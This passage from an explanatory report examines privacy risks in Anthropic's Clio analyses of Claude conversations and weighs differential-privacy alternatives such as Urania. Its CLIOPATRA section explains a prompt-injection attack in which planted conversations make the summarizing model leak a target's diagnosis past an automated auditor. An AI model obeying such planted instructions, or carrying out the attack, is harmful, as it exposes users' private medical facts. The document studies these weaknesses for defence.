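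The subject of the conversation could also produce both behaviors. Lu and colleagues found that open-weight models drifted from their usual character in philosophical discussions about AI. People who start such discussions are presumably already intellectually engaged, and Claude might seem eccentric with anyone who raised the topic.

Some of the link may come from the labeling, because Claude labeled both its own side of each conversation and the user's. If a friendly tone makes Claude more likely to label the assistant warm and the user positive, the two labels will agree more often than the behaviors do.

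Even if warmth does make people happier, the result wouldn't show whether Claude stays warm with the same person across conversations. Suppose that 1,000 people have 10 conversations each, and that Claude is warm in half of the 10,000. Users are positive in 70% of the warm conversations and 30% of the others. Everybody might get five warm conversations and five cool ones, depending on the day, or Claude might always be warm with 500 people and never with the other 500. A table of how often warmth and good moods occur together would be identical in both cases, but only the second could involve per-user divergence. As with flattery, telling the two cases apart would take several conversations from each person.

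### Reading the clusters with care

Anthropic wrote guidance for its partners on what conclusions the clusters can support, and published it with the data. Much of the guidance applies to facets that ask Claude to judge behavior or feelings, which is the kind Oxford needs.

If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even when there is nothing to find. Suppose a facet is "What did Claude do wrong?" and the conversation is the one about the beekeeper's letter to the parish council. If Claude's help was fine, the answer might be that it should have asked about her deadline. Thousands of such answers would form clusters about failures to ask for context, and an analyst might conclude that Claude fails constantly. Anthropic recommends including an option such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select conversations that have a problem.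 Stanford took the second approach. It used one question to identify conversations with friction, then asked about the causes only in those.

The descriptions also tend to make problems sound worse than they are. In the prompt for naming clusters, names "that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", which helps the tool find real harms but also produces false alarms. Claude also tends to exaggerate problems on its own. Anthropic notes that cluster descriptions can label ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". A cluster's name may therefore fit its worst conversations better than its typical ones.

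Cluster sizes are unstable because the boundaries are partly arbitrary. Two runs on the same conversations will produce different clusters. Claude may describe one behavior in several ways, which splits it across clusters, and Anthropic merges groups that are too small to release on their own. If a cluster about flattery contained 800 conversations in one run and 1,000 in the next, Claude might not have become more flattering. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using the clusters to see what each category contains.

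The guidance also repeats the 2024 finding that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster, which would be about 7,500 in a run of 250,000. Anthropic did not originally validate facets about Claude's behavior or users' emotions, so the error rate for Oxford's questions could be much higher. Anthropic advises against treating such clusters as validated findings or precise measurements. Oxford's early results about which behaviors occur together depend on these judgments about behavior and emotions.

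### What would count as a privacy failure

Sharing results with outsiders, and then with the public, raises the risk of re-identification. Anthropic wrote a threat model, a document that sets out which attackers a system must withstand and what would count as a successful attack.

It names four harms. An attacker might connect a particular person to something they discussed with Claude, such as their bankruptcy, or infer a sensitive fact about someone that the data never states, such as a serious illness. An attacker might also learn something about the members of a small, recognizable group, such as a local religious congregation, or discover a company's unannounced product plans.

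The imagined attacker is an outsider modeled on the UK data protection regulator's "motivated intruder", a competent person who wants to identify someone and will use any public source to do it. Anthropic assumes the attacker has the best AI models available and knows how the tool works, which facets the researchers used and when the conversations took place. The attacker can search news archives, social media and public records, and compare the results with other published datasets.

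Anthropic then applies three tests from draft European guidelines on anonymization:

- **Isolation:** no combination of details in the data may be unique to one person.
- **Linkage:** nobody may be able to match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- **Inference:** the data must not support a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

An attack can succeed without singling out one person. Whether a group is too small depends on how sensitive the subject is. Anthropic would worry much less about narrowing a cluster to 20 people who like swimming than to 20 who want advice on ending a relationship. This standard goes further than Clio's original auditor, which did not account for sensitivity.

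Readers can also get around minimum group sizes by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users show low frustration and 29% medium. The tool withholds the third category because it is too small, but any reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. On a strict reading, this appears to fail the isolation test, because only one conversation has that combination of topic and mood. Anthropic counts it as a harm only if it leads to one of the four disclosures. That is defensible as long as nobody can tell whose conversation it was, but readers can sometimes deduce groups smaller than the published minimum.

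The threat model does not cover what Anthropic's own staff could learn or the security of its servers. It would therefore be of little use for assessing a project like OpenAI's study of voice users, where the main risk came from the company's own employees. Anthropic considers planted conversations an impractical way to attack its system, but outside researchers disagree.

### Why following people would change the risk

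An attacker might try to combine several studies, because someone who appeared as a beekeeper in one dataset and as a person with heart disease in another would be easier to identify from both. Anthropic considers this ineffective at present because each study draws its own random sample from its own period, so the same person is unlikely to appear twice, and nothing connects the appearances if they do. It says it would revisit this judgment if it ran several studies on one sample or supported research over time.

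Those are the studies that could detect per-user divergence. Each additional conversation from the beekeeper would make a change in Claude's behavior easier to see but would also add a detail that might identify her.

Anthropic has followed users over time outside the pilot. Its *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on December 2, reports that among about 2,000 Claude users, wellbeing tended to be more closely related to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) reports that the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to data on their use. The study was mainly about people's lives, not whether Claude treated them differently.

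Researchers can also ask people to share their own chat histories. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, built a privacy-preserving tool for this and received 140,000 prompts from 52 people, about 2,700 each. They studied how individuals' reliance on AI for personal questions changed over time, and found that people were often unaware of how much they relied on it. A history that long could show whether an assistant had changed how it treated someone. But if an assistant behaved strangely with 1% of its users, there would be about a 59% chance that a random group of 52 included none of them.

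### The Imperial College audit

Before releasing the data, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to attack it. Anthropic gave the team two weeks and shared the threat model and the clusters it planned to publish. It also provided $1,000 in Claude credits and offered more if needed.

The auditors could not identify any user and found no violation of the threat model. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the cluster's description contained distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a violation, since knowing that some people use a popular program doesn't reveal who they are, and it did not redact the cluster.

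The result still shows that distinctive text can survive both the summary of each conversation and the description of the whole group. It probably survived because many users' conversations contained the same text. A private detail normally appears in only one person's chats, so it is less likely to reach the description. A company's internal software could be an exception if many employees used it. But the pilot left out business accounts, and Anthropic considers such a leak very unlikely.

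The audit is good evidence about these three datasets, and it was a harder test than having a Claude model grade the descriptions. It doesn't show that future datasets will be equally safe, because other facets could bring out more revealing details. Two weeks is also short compared with how long published data stays available, and attackers will have better AI models later. Anthropic plans to keep working with outside auditors and to try the Imperial team's linking method on future releases itself. It will also change how Claude writes cluster descriptions so that they copy distinctive wording less often.

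Anthropic says the most effective remedy is to require more users in each cluster, and it plans to raise the minimum substantially. This would also hide more of the rare behavior that researchers might want to find. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, for example, a behavior would have to appear in at least one in 5,000 to form its own cluster if the minimum were 50 users, and in at least one in 500 if the minimum were 500. In Anthropic's study of disempowerment, conversations with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs occurred about once in 1,300, which would be often enough to meet the 50-user minimum but not the 500-user one.

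## Attempts to extract private facts from the summaries

The Imperial College auditors searched clusters that Anthropic had already produced. An attacker could also try to influence what Clio produces, because anyone can talk to Claude, and Clio may group an attacker's conversations with a stranger's. Researchers from University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google built such an attack and tested it on their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's. They describe it in *CLIOPATRA*, a paper at the 2026 NeurIPS machine learning conference.

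### How planted conversations get past the safeguards

Suppose the beekeeper has asked Claude about an illness, and a neighbor who knows her age and one of her symptoms wants to learn the diagnosis. The neighbor opens several Claude accounts and plants dozens of conversations about a woman of that age with that symptom. If an Anthropic study samples these conversations along with the beekeeper's, Clio may put them all in one cluster. The neighbor then looks through the published summaries for one about such a woman, hoping it names the beekeeper's disease.

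The attack works only if all four of Clio's safeguards fail. The model that summarizes single conversations has instructions to leave out private details. It will probably omit the beekeeper's name, but it may keep her illness because the conversation is about it. In the researchers' tests with Claude models, 49% of summaries kept the disease, 53% the person's gender, 27% symptoms and 22% age. The attacker can't influence this step, so the attack can't reveal a disease that the model leaves out.

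A minimum group size protects people by hiding them among others, but the neighbor wrote almost all the other conversations in this cluster. The minimum can even help the neighbor. If the neighbor plants slightly too few conversations to meet it, Clio will publish the cluster only if somebody else's conversation joins them.

The model that describes the cluster should mention only what most of the conversations have in common, which would exclude a disease that appears in just one. The attacker gets around this with prompt injection, which means writing text that a model mistakes for instructions. The planted conversations include an instruction to report medical details. The automated auditor is then the only remaining check before people read the description.

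### One hundred invented patients

The researchers created 100 patients from a synthetic medical database that covers 47 diseases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a chatbot message about each patient, stating the person's age, gender, symptoms and disease. The researchers targeted one patient at a time, mixing that patient's message and the planted conversations into a random sample of usually 1,000 WildChat conversations. They built versions of Clio with models from four families: Claude, Qwen, Gemma and Llama.

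The simulated attacker always names a disease. If the summaries don't reveal one, Sonnet 4.5 guesses from the facts the attacker already knows and a list of possible diseases. Guessing alone was right for 22% of patients when the attacker knew their age, gender and one symptom, and for 50% when the attacker knew five symptoms. A success rate from these experiments is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many successes were guesses.

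The headline figure in the NeurIPS version is a success rate of up to 65%, which matches the share of patients whose disease the attacker could read from a summary when Clio ran on Qwen models. With Claude models, that share was 17%. The attacker named the right disease for 34% to 39% of patients in the Claude runs, but this includes correct guesses. Out of 100 patients, the attacker would read 17 diseases from summaries and correctly guess 22% of the other 83, for a total of about 35. The 34% figure comes from a simple text search of the summaries. The 39% figure comes from having Sonnet 4.5 interpret them, since a language model can work out that a "kidney infection" may be pyelonephritis.

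These are the results for the Claude version:

| Conversations analyzed | Symptoms known | Right disease, including guesses | Right disease by guessing alone | Disease read from a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 34–39% | 22% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 63% | 50% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 52% | 50% | 2% |

The attack became much weaker in larger samples because the planted conversations were less likely to end up in the patient's cluster. At 100,000 conversations, the attacker could read the disease of only two out of 100 patients, despite knowing five symptoms of each. With 100 patients tested, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Anthropic's pilot studies each used about 250,000 conversations, a larger sample than any the researchers tested.

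The researchers argue that privacy should be judged by the worst case, so exposing even a few people is a serious breach. That standard is sensible for the two patients concerned, but it doesn't make the 65% figure a good estimate of the danger to an ordinary Claude user.

### Knowing which answers to trust

An attacker can also abstain when the summaries don't name a disease. In these experiments, the attacker's precision, or the share of given answers that were right, was then 100%. With Claude models and one known symptom, the attacker would answer for 17 patients and be right about all of them, instead of answering for 100 and being right about 34. This makes the attack more dangerous than its success rate suggests, because a blackmailer has little use for a diagnosis that is probably wrong. At 100,000 conversations, the attacker gave only two answers, both right, which is too few to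 establish the precision at that scale.

Precision might also be lower on real data. Each experiment contained one target, and the attacker could be sure that person's conversation was in the data. Among millions of real users, the neighbor's planted conversations might be grouped with those of another woman of the same age with the same headaches. The neighbor would then confidently attribute a stranger's disease to the beekeeper. A rare set of symptoms would reduce this risk, but the neighbor would still need to know that the beekeeper had told Claude about her illness.

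### Why the auditor approved the leaks

The researchers used all four model families to test the auditor on 205 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted a disease. The auditor scored none of them low enough for removal and gave 56.6% the best score, 5. Using Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for every family made no difference.

The auditor justified its high scores on the grounds that the descriptions contained no names or places and the symptoms were generic. This is defensible on Clio's scale. An age and a few symptoms identify someone only to a reader who already has that person in mind, and the scale doesn't measure what such a reader could learn.

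Anthropic's 2026 threat model does cover such inferences, so even a better model applying the 2024 scale might approve descriptions that fail Anthropic's current standard.

### Leaks without an attacker

Private details can also get into summaries by accident. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2026, first released in 2025), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues examined names that models fail to recognize as names. They collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organization, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. For example, the surname Adomite is one letter away from the mineral adamite.

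The researchers put these names into two-sentence texts that could be about either a person or a thing, and asked 12 language models to find the private details. The models detected these names 20% to 40% less often than common American first names. In a survey, 204 people recognized 66% of a selection of names that models often missed, compared with 97% of ordinary names.

Pham and colleagues then tested the step in which Clio summarizes a single conversation. They used Claude models and simulated users who wanted help paraphrasing one of the texts. The summaries included the unusual name in 3.9% of cases. When the user also asked the assistant to keep the name intact even if it looked like a typo, the rate rose to 18.2%. The summarizing model apparently followed a request meant for the assistant. The CLIOPATRA attack exploits the same weakness, but here the user meant no harm and exposed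 only their own text.

The 18.2% is an average over five categories with very different rates. The rate was 35% for names that resemble minerals and below 1% for those that resemble organizations or syndromes. An unusual name alone didn't cause more leaks. Common names appeared in 7.6% of summaries with or without the extra request, mostly because some, such as Austin and Virginia, are also places.

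Clio's auditor did better on these summaries than on the medical ones. Summaries that leaked an unusual name because of the extra request scored 2.3 on average, low enough to be removed, but the average for mineral-like names was 3.35, high enough to pass. The auditor seems better at detecting a stray name than at recognizing that several ordinary facts together describe one person.

A name would still have to get into the description of a whole cluster to reach analysts, and the names study didn't test whether this happens. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured leaks in cluster summaries, using a simpler program than Clio. Mehta planted "canaries", most of them made-up contact details that would be easy to recognize if they reappeared, in about 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations.

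The program sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and described each by quoting examples from it. Summaries for 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted canaries (96%) exposed somebody by leaking at least one. But only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked (2.8%).

Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and filtered the remaining summaries for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers. No canaries leaked, which is unsurprising because the filter also looked for canary-like strings. The experiment doesn't show how much the minimum cluster size contributed. A filter of this kind would also miss identifying details that don't match a pattern, such as a description of a beekeeper in dispute with her parish council.

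The defenses reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, but the 22 withheld clusters contained only about 7% of the canaries. A minimum group size can therefore remove many unusual topics but little of the data.

The 96% figure has little bearing on Clio, because Clio's model writes its own descriptions instead of quoting users. Neither the names study nor the canary test measures how often a detail from one real person's chat reaches Anthropic's analysts.

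### Would the attack work on real conversations?

The CLIOPATRA researchers reported their attack to Clio's developers, who commented on its feasibility and acknowledged the overall risk. The developers were exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on access to Clio. In its August 2026 threat model, Anthropic calls planting conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

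Random sampling is its strongest argument. Suppose a study randomly samples 1% of conversations. If the beekeeper has mentioned her illness in only one, there is a 99% chance that the study will leave that conversation out, however many the neighbor plants. The neighbor would also have to plant about 5,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample. Sampling protects frequent users less well. If the beekeeper had discussed her illness in 50 conversations, the study would have about a 39% chance of including at least one.

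Anthropic also points out that it reveals a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what the researchers would ask about them. The experiments didn't test how much this uncertainty would hinder an attack. The planted text was written for a question about the user's overall request and might fail with a different question. An attacker could get around the unknown dates by planting conversations for months, but this would cost more and increase the chance of being caught.

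To show that attackers can produce enough conversations, the researchers cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It describes a campaign by the Chinese technology company Alibaba that reached nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The campaign aimed to copy Claude's abilities, not to influence studies of its users, and Anthropic detected it and banned accounts. Still, it suggests that a well-funded attacker could plant far more than 5,000 conversations, though it doesn't show that a neighbor with a few accounts could do the same.

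The automated auditor failed in the experiments, but Anthropic's staff also read every cluster description in the pilot before sharing it. The researchers built a stealthier version of the attack that replaces the patient's age and gender with a marker known only to the attacker. With Claude models, this version worked about as well as the original, and only 18% of the summaries mentioned age or gender. It is unclear whether human reviewers would have noticed anything odd, because none took part in the test.

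The two sides also disagree about attackers' motives. If only employees can read Clio's output, an outside attacker needs an accomplice at the company. The researchers reply to Anthropic that publishing results and giving outsiders access strengthen the motive for an attack, and that audits should assume stronger attackers. Anthropic published results and gave outsiders access in its pilot, and it hopes to expand the program.

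In *Research highlight*, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted writes that the 2024 Clio paper did not consider planted data, although researchers have known for decades that attackers can defeat minimum group sizes by adding their own records. Ted concedes that Clio may not need formal guarantees in practice, because Anthropic samples conversations and was probably not sharing the data publicly. Conversations are still sampled, but the pilot's results are now public.

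Anthropic also considers a malicious researcher who designs a study to expose people. It argues that its staff would notice, because they review each design and try it on WildChat first. However, it assesses this threat separately from planting. Someone who did both would know the study's questions and perhaps its dates, which would remove much of the uncertainty that makes planting impractical. Three partners whom Anthropic already trusted pose little risk of this, but a larger program would have to rely more on vetting.

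The Imperial College audit can't resolve the dispute, because the auditors could not plant anything. No one has shown that the attack works on Anthropic's system, either. Anthropic tells users on its help page that extensive testing has validated that Clio's outputs contain "no identifiable private information". The published tests support this claim much better for ordinary conversations than for deliberate attacks.

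Anthropic could test this attack directly by planting conversations about invented patients in a real study and checking whether the patients' diseases appear in the cluster descriptions. Researchers could also avoid written descriptions when they don't need them. If researchers studying flattery have a model answer only yes or no about each conversation and publish the totals, a planted conversation can still distort the count, but the model writes no summary that could reveal the beekeeper's diagnosis.

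## Summaries with a mathematical privacy guarantee

Publishing only totals would not fully protect the beekeeper from a neighbor who plants conversations. Suppose the neighbor plants 60 conversations about a rare illness and the company reports a total of 61. If nobody else is likely to have mentioned the illness, the extra conversation is probably the beekeeper's. Differential privacy blocks this subtraction by making published results slightly random, in a way that limits how much any one record can affect them.

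### What the guarantee promises

Let M be a procedure that analyzes a dataset and publishes a result, with some randomness. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, the record can multiply that probability by at most 2.7, and at ε = 5, by at most 148. The parameter δ is a small allowance for failure, often one in a million or less.

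Suppose the neighbor thinks there is a 1% chance that the beekeeper's conversation is in the data. If δ is zero, a publication can raise that estimate to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, and at most 60% at ε = 5. Real attackers usually learn less.

The inequality has to hold for every dataset, including one full of planted conversations that would get around a minimum group size requirement. The guarantee also doesn't depend on a language model following an instruction to leave out private details.

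The guarantee covers only what a person's own record adds. If a study finds that most beekeepers in a district are fighting their councils, a beekeeper's neighbor can draw conclusions about her even if she has never used an AI assistant. Protection also weakens with repeated publication. Under the simplest rule, the epsilons add up, so a person whose data went into 52 weekly reports at ε = 1 would have a total of 52, which means almost no protection. Tighter accounting can reduce that total, but long-running studies of the same people will always protect them less than a single study would.

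### Adding noise to a count

To protect a count, software can add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The spread of this noise depends on

scale = sensitivity ÷ ε

where the sensitivity is the most that one record can change the count. The standard deviation is about 1.4 times the scale.

One conversation can change the neighbor's count by 1, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. True counts of 60 and 61 could both come out as 60 or 63. The neighbor can no longer be sure whether there was an extra conversation, but an analyst can still easily tell whether the illness comes up 60 times or 600.

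### How Urania writes summaries from keywords

Noise is harder to add to a written description than to a number, which is one reason Anthropic gave for not using differential privacy in Clio. Google's Urania avoids this problem by publishing noisy information about keywords and having a language model write descriptions from the keywords alone.

Like Clio, Urania summarizes each conversation and turns the summary into an embedding. It then groups the embeddings with a private version of k-means. In ordinary k-means, one unusual conversation can pull a cluster's center toward itself. The private version limits that influence and outputs only the centers. Urania assigns each conversation to its nearest center but never publishes the assignments. It adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size falls below a threshold.

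Urania also needs a list of permitted keywords. In one version, a language model suggests three to five for every conversation. The software counts how many conversations share each keyword, adds noise to the counts, and keeps only the keywords whose noisy count is high enough. A model then cuts the remaining several thousand to about 200. The name of the beekeeper's village would almost certainly be removed, because hardly anyone else would mention it, but "local government" might stay.

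For each conversation in a sample from each cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from the list. The software counts how often each keyword was picked, adds noise scaled to the limit of five per conversation, and keeps the keywords with the highest resulting counts. An empty cluster that passed the size threshold only because of noise gets random keywords.

Finally, a language model writes a title and a two-sentence description using only the keywords, not the conversations or summaries. An attacker's hidden instructions could still change which keywords the planted conversations contribute, but they can't make this model repeat the beekeeper's diagnosis, because it never receives her text. If the keyword list includes her disease, as in the version used for the privacy tests in *CLIOPATRA*, the noise in the keyword counts protects her.

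### What Urania loses

Google's researchers compared Urania with their simplified version of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured how many of the topics in the Clio-style summaries also appeared in Urania's. The total ε below adds up the amounts they spent on the keyword list, the clustering, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts:

| Google's label | Total ε | Most that one conversation can multiply a probability | Topics kept |
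|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 148 | 8% |

With no noise, Urania kept 91% of the topics, so most of the loss comes from the privacy protection, not the use of keywords. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Even at the "high privacy" setting's ε, the neighbor's estimate could in theory rise from 1% to 60%.

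A language model preferred Urania's summaries to the Clio-style system's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence that Urania's summaries are more useful, because both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored the summaries separately. For one conversation, in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio-style title was "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

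The leakage test in *Urania* is no more decisive. The researchers wrote 100 artificial conversations, one of them about a sensitive medical subject. They ran each system 200 times, included the sensitive conversation in half of the runs, and tried to work out from the summaries which runs contained it. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, they scored 0.58 against the Clio-style system and 0.53 against Urania. With 100 runs of each kind, chance typically moves such a score by about 0.04, so the difference could easily be luck. The test also used ε = 21, at which the formal guarantee gives almost no protection. Urania's mathematical proof is a better argument for it, provided the company chooses a small ε.

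### Protecting a conversation or a person

Urania's proof covers one conversation. If the beekeeper had 50 conversations, the ε for removing all of them could be 50 times as large. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* that this leaves no fixed limit on how much a frequent user might reveal.

A very small ε per conversation makes this less of a problem. Google has since applied Urania to 2.1 million real conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images, as Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) report in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*. All their published statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, and they also dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. Someone with 25 conversations in the dataset would have a total ε of at most 1, and someone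 with 100 would have at most 4.

Random sampling probably helped them reach such a low figure while still describing roughly 800 clusters. If software includes each conversation with probability q and runs an analysis with parameter ε on the sample, the guarantee for all the conversations it might have picked is

ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

On a 1% sample of conversations, an analysis with ε = 1.6 has an overall ε of about 0.04. This quantifies Anthropic's argument that an attacker can't know whether a study will include a particular conversation.

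However, the Gemini study provides little evidence about per-user divergence. Its data contain no information about users, so Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not tell whether people change how they ask for images as they gain experience. They also analyzed users' requests, not the images Gemini generated in response.

Razeghi's own method can protect everything a person wrote. It starts with a fixed list of concepts and measures how much each user's texts express them. If a user's total exceeds a limit B, the software scales down all of that user's contributions to meet the limit. It then adds noise scaled to B. With a limit of 10, a user with a total of 50 would have every contribution reduced to a fifth of its size. Because the concepts stay the same, analysts can also compare one period with the next, which is difficult with clusters that change from run to run. Razeghi tested this per-user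 protection on Amazon and Yelp reviews, not on chatbot conversations.

### Newer ways to describe conversations

Much of Urania's loss comes from private clustering, which produces fewer and worse-placed centers as ε shrinks. *CALLIOPE* (2026), by Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues at Google, uses no embeddings. The software makes a noisy count of keywords, a language model proposes topics from those counts, and a model assigns each conversation to one topic. The process then repeats within each topic.

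With a smaller ε, fewer keywords survive and the topics become broader. In an extreme case, none survive and the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. The list might look sensible even though the conversations had no influence on it. In tests on short public texts, a language model matched examples to CALLIOPE's descriptions more reliably than to Urania's. The two were about equally good at grouping similar texts, so the improvement is mainly in the descriptions. CALLIOPE also costs more. Cohen and colleagues put the price at about $175 for a collection of over a million short requests, compared with $40 for Urania. They protect each document separately and leave protecting everything a person wrote to future work.

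*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) publishes a table instead of descriptions. Its software labels every conversation on several attributes, such as its subject and the kind of answer the assistant gave. It then creates a table of artificial conversations in which these attributes occur together about as often as in the real data. Analysts can query the table as many times as they like without any further loss of privacy.

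At ε = 1, a language model correctly answered 63% of factual questions about WildChat from this table but only 6% from Urania's summaries. The comparison favors the table because Chen and colleagues designed it around the kinds of questions they wanted to answer, whereas Urania is for open-ended exploration. Still, a study of flattery needs to answer factual questions, such as whether an assistant gives in more often when users object.

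The table preserves long sequences poorly. When the researchers used it to record the order of topics within a conversation, it contained too many short sequences and failed to recover the longer ones, even at ε = 10. An assistant's gradual change toward one person over dozens of chats would also be a long sequence.

### Keeping the company away from the data

Urania protects people's privacy from readers of the published results, but it doesn't stop employees with access to the conversations from reading them. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a Google system that addresses this problem. Google has used the system with the Recorder app on its Pixel phones.

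The system uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted and lets outsiders verify which program it is running. The phones of users who have agreed to help improve the app encrypt some of their transcripts and attach a list of permitted processing steps. A key service, also in protected hardware, releases the decryption keys only to programs on that list. Inside the trusted execution environment, a small language model sorts each transcript into a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The software counts the transcripts in each category and adds noise to the totals, and Google receives only the noisy totals.

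The secure hardware stops Google's staff from reading the transcripts before the software adds noise. The noise protects users from people who see the published totals, which could otherwise reveal something about one user even if the hardware kept every transcript secret. Slides from a 2026 talk at a USENIX conference illustrate this risk with a recording about an encounter with aliens, a category the system would withhold. Because the software adds the noise last, the guarantee holds whatever question Google asks the language model, even one designed to identify a particular user.

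Outsiders can inspect the code and check that the hardware runs it, so they have to trust the hardware but not Google's account of how it handles the data. In the technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of programs or the length of encrypted files might leak information. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* presents a later design that adds a cryptographic method of combining data to reduce reliance on the hardware.

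The two 2025 accounts also differ on what the guarantee protects. Lagzdin and Ramage describe it as a user-level guarantee with ε = 1, but Cheu and colleagues say it covers a single upload from a device. The two descriptions are equivalent only if each user makes one upload in the period the guarantee covers.

Apple adds the noise even earlier, on the user's own device. To learn which requests are popular in Genmoji, its feature for generating custom emoji, it asks randomly chosen devices whether a particular phrase has appeared on them. A device sometimes sends the true answer and sometimes a random one. Apple can estimate how common the phrase is from all the answers together, but it can't tell whether any single answer is true. For longer texts such as emails, Apple sends the devices artificial messages in numerical form. Each device compares these with a few recent emails and reports,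 again with noise, which artificial message is closest. The emails never leave the device, so Apple's staff can't read them and hackers can't steal them from its servers.

This makes the results much less accurate. Suppose a million devices each answer a yes-or-no question truthfully 73% of the time and falsely 27% of the time, which gives ε = 1. Apple could correct for the false answers, but its estimate of the number of true yeses would have a standard deviation of about 960. If a trusted system had collected the true answers and added noise once, the standard deviation would be 1.4. Apple sets its noise so that it can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it.

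### Counting users who get different treatment

Suppose a company wants to publish how unevenly its assistant flatters people. It sorts a million users into five groups according to how often the assistant flattered them, from 0–20% of their conversations to 80–100%. Each user belongs to exactly one group, so removing someone changes one count by 1. At ε = 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the guarantee covers all of a person's conversations.

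This would easily distinguish the two imagined worlds with the same overall rate of flattery. The top group would contain nobody if the assistant flattered every user in 1% of their conversations, and 10,000 people if it always flattered the same 1% of users.

Counts of much smaller groups would also remain usable. If the top group had 60 users, the published number would fall between 57 and 63 about 95% of the time. But if the company divided those 60 evenly among 30 countries, each cell would contain two people. Noise would turn a 2 into anything from −1 to 5, and an empty cell into anything from −3 to 3, so readers couldn't tell them apart.

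Small cells are even harder to report if their labels come from the conversations. A label such as "disputes about beehives" can itself identify someone, so the software has to withhold any label whose noisy count is too low. Under the formula in *Urania*, with ε set to 1 and δ to one in a million, the noisy count must exceed 14. A label that applied to two users would pass this threshold about once in 700,000 attempts, and one that applied to 60 would always pass.

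Counting conversations instead of users requires much more noise. If each user can contribute up to 50 conversations, removing one user can change the total by as much as 50, so the same protection requires 50 times the noise, with a standard deviation of about 71. If the 60 users had three flattering conversations each, the true total would be 180, but the published total could easily be anywhere from 30 to 330. The noise would be as small relative to the total as it is for the count of users only if all 60 reached the limit of 50.

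The company also has to choose that limit without revealing anyone's data. Cheu and colleagues show how an exact statistic could leak a user's data. Suppose an analyst sets the limit at the 83rd percentile of categories per user, and every user except Alice is a fake created by an attacker, with 82 belonging to one category each and 17 belonging to two. Alice's number is then the 83rd percentile, so the limit reveals whether she belongs to one category or two. Google's system therefore adds randomness to this step too.

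A company can therefore publish statistics about differences between users with a strong privacy guarantee for each person, as long as enough users share the pattern. The guarantee doesn't make the statistics correct. If a classifier wrongly placed one user in 10,000 in the top group, it would add about 100 people to the real 60, a far larger error than the noise introduces.

To place a user in the right group, software also has to link that person's conversations before it adds any noise. Differential privacy does not limit what the company's staff can see at that stage. Cheu and colleagues were working on a way to do this linking inside secure hardware, with an identifier that Google's other servers couldn't read. That would suit recordings that otherwise stay on a phone. Chatbot companies usually store conversations under users' accounts, so secure hardware could keep analysts from seeing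 the linked records, but the company would still have them.

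## Consent, purpose and linking records to people

Even if every safeguard worked and nobody could learn anything about the beekeeper from a published summary, a model would still have read her letter to the parish council for a purpose unrelated to helping her write it. If the company was studying emotional use, the model might also have recorded that she seemed lonely. She didn't ask for this and may never find out.

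### The companies' case

OpenAI and Anthropic both emphasize that no person reads the chats. OpenAI's summary of its largest study of ChatGPT use says that automated tools sorted users' messages and that its researchers did not read them. Anthropic promises that its employees have no access to raw conversations in research with Clio and that the research extracts only general patterns. On this view, users lose very little, since a model has to read every message anyway to answer it.

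Anthropic also argues that not knowing how people use AI does harm, because the public needs evidence from real use to govern the technology well. Other industries have clustered and summarized text for years, so for Tamkin and colleagues the remaining question is whether it is ethical to do this to conversations with an assistant. They think it is, given Clio's safeguards and the benefit to society.

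The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, shares part of this view. In *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), it warned that policymakers can't address harms they don't know about. It also acknowledged that people enter personal information they don't want or expect a company to share, but considered the problem manageable.

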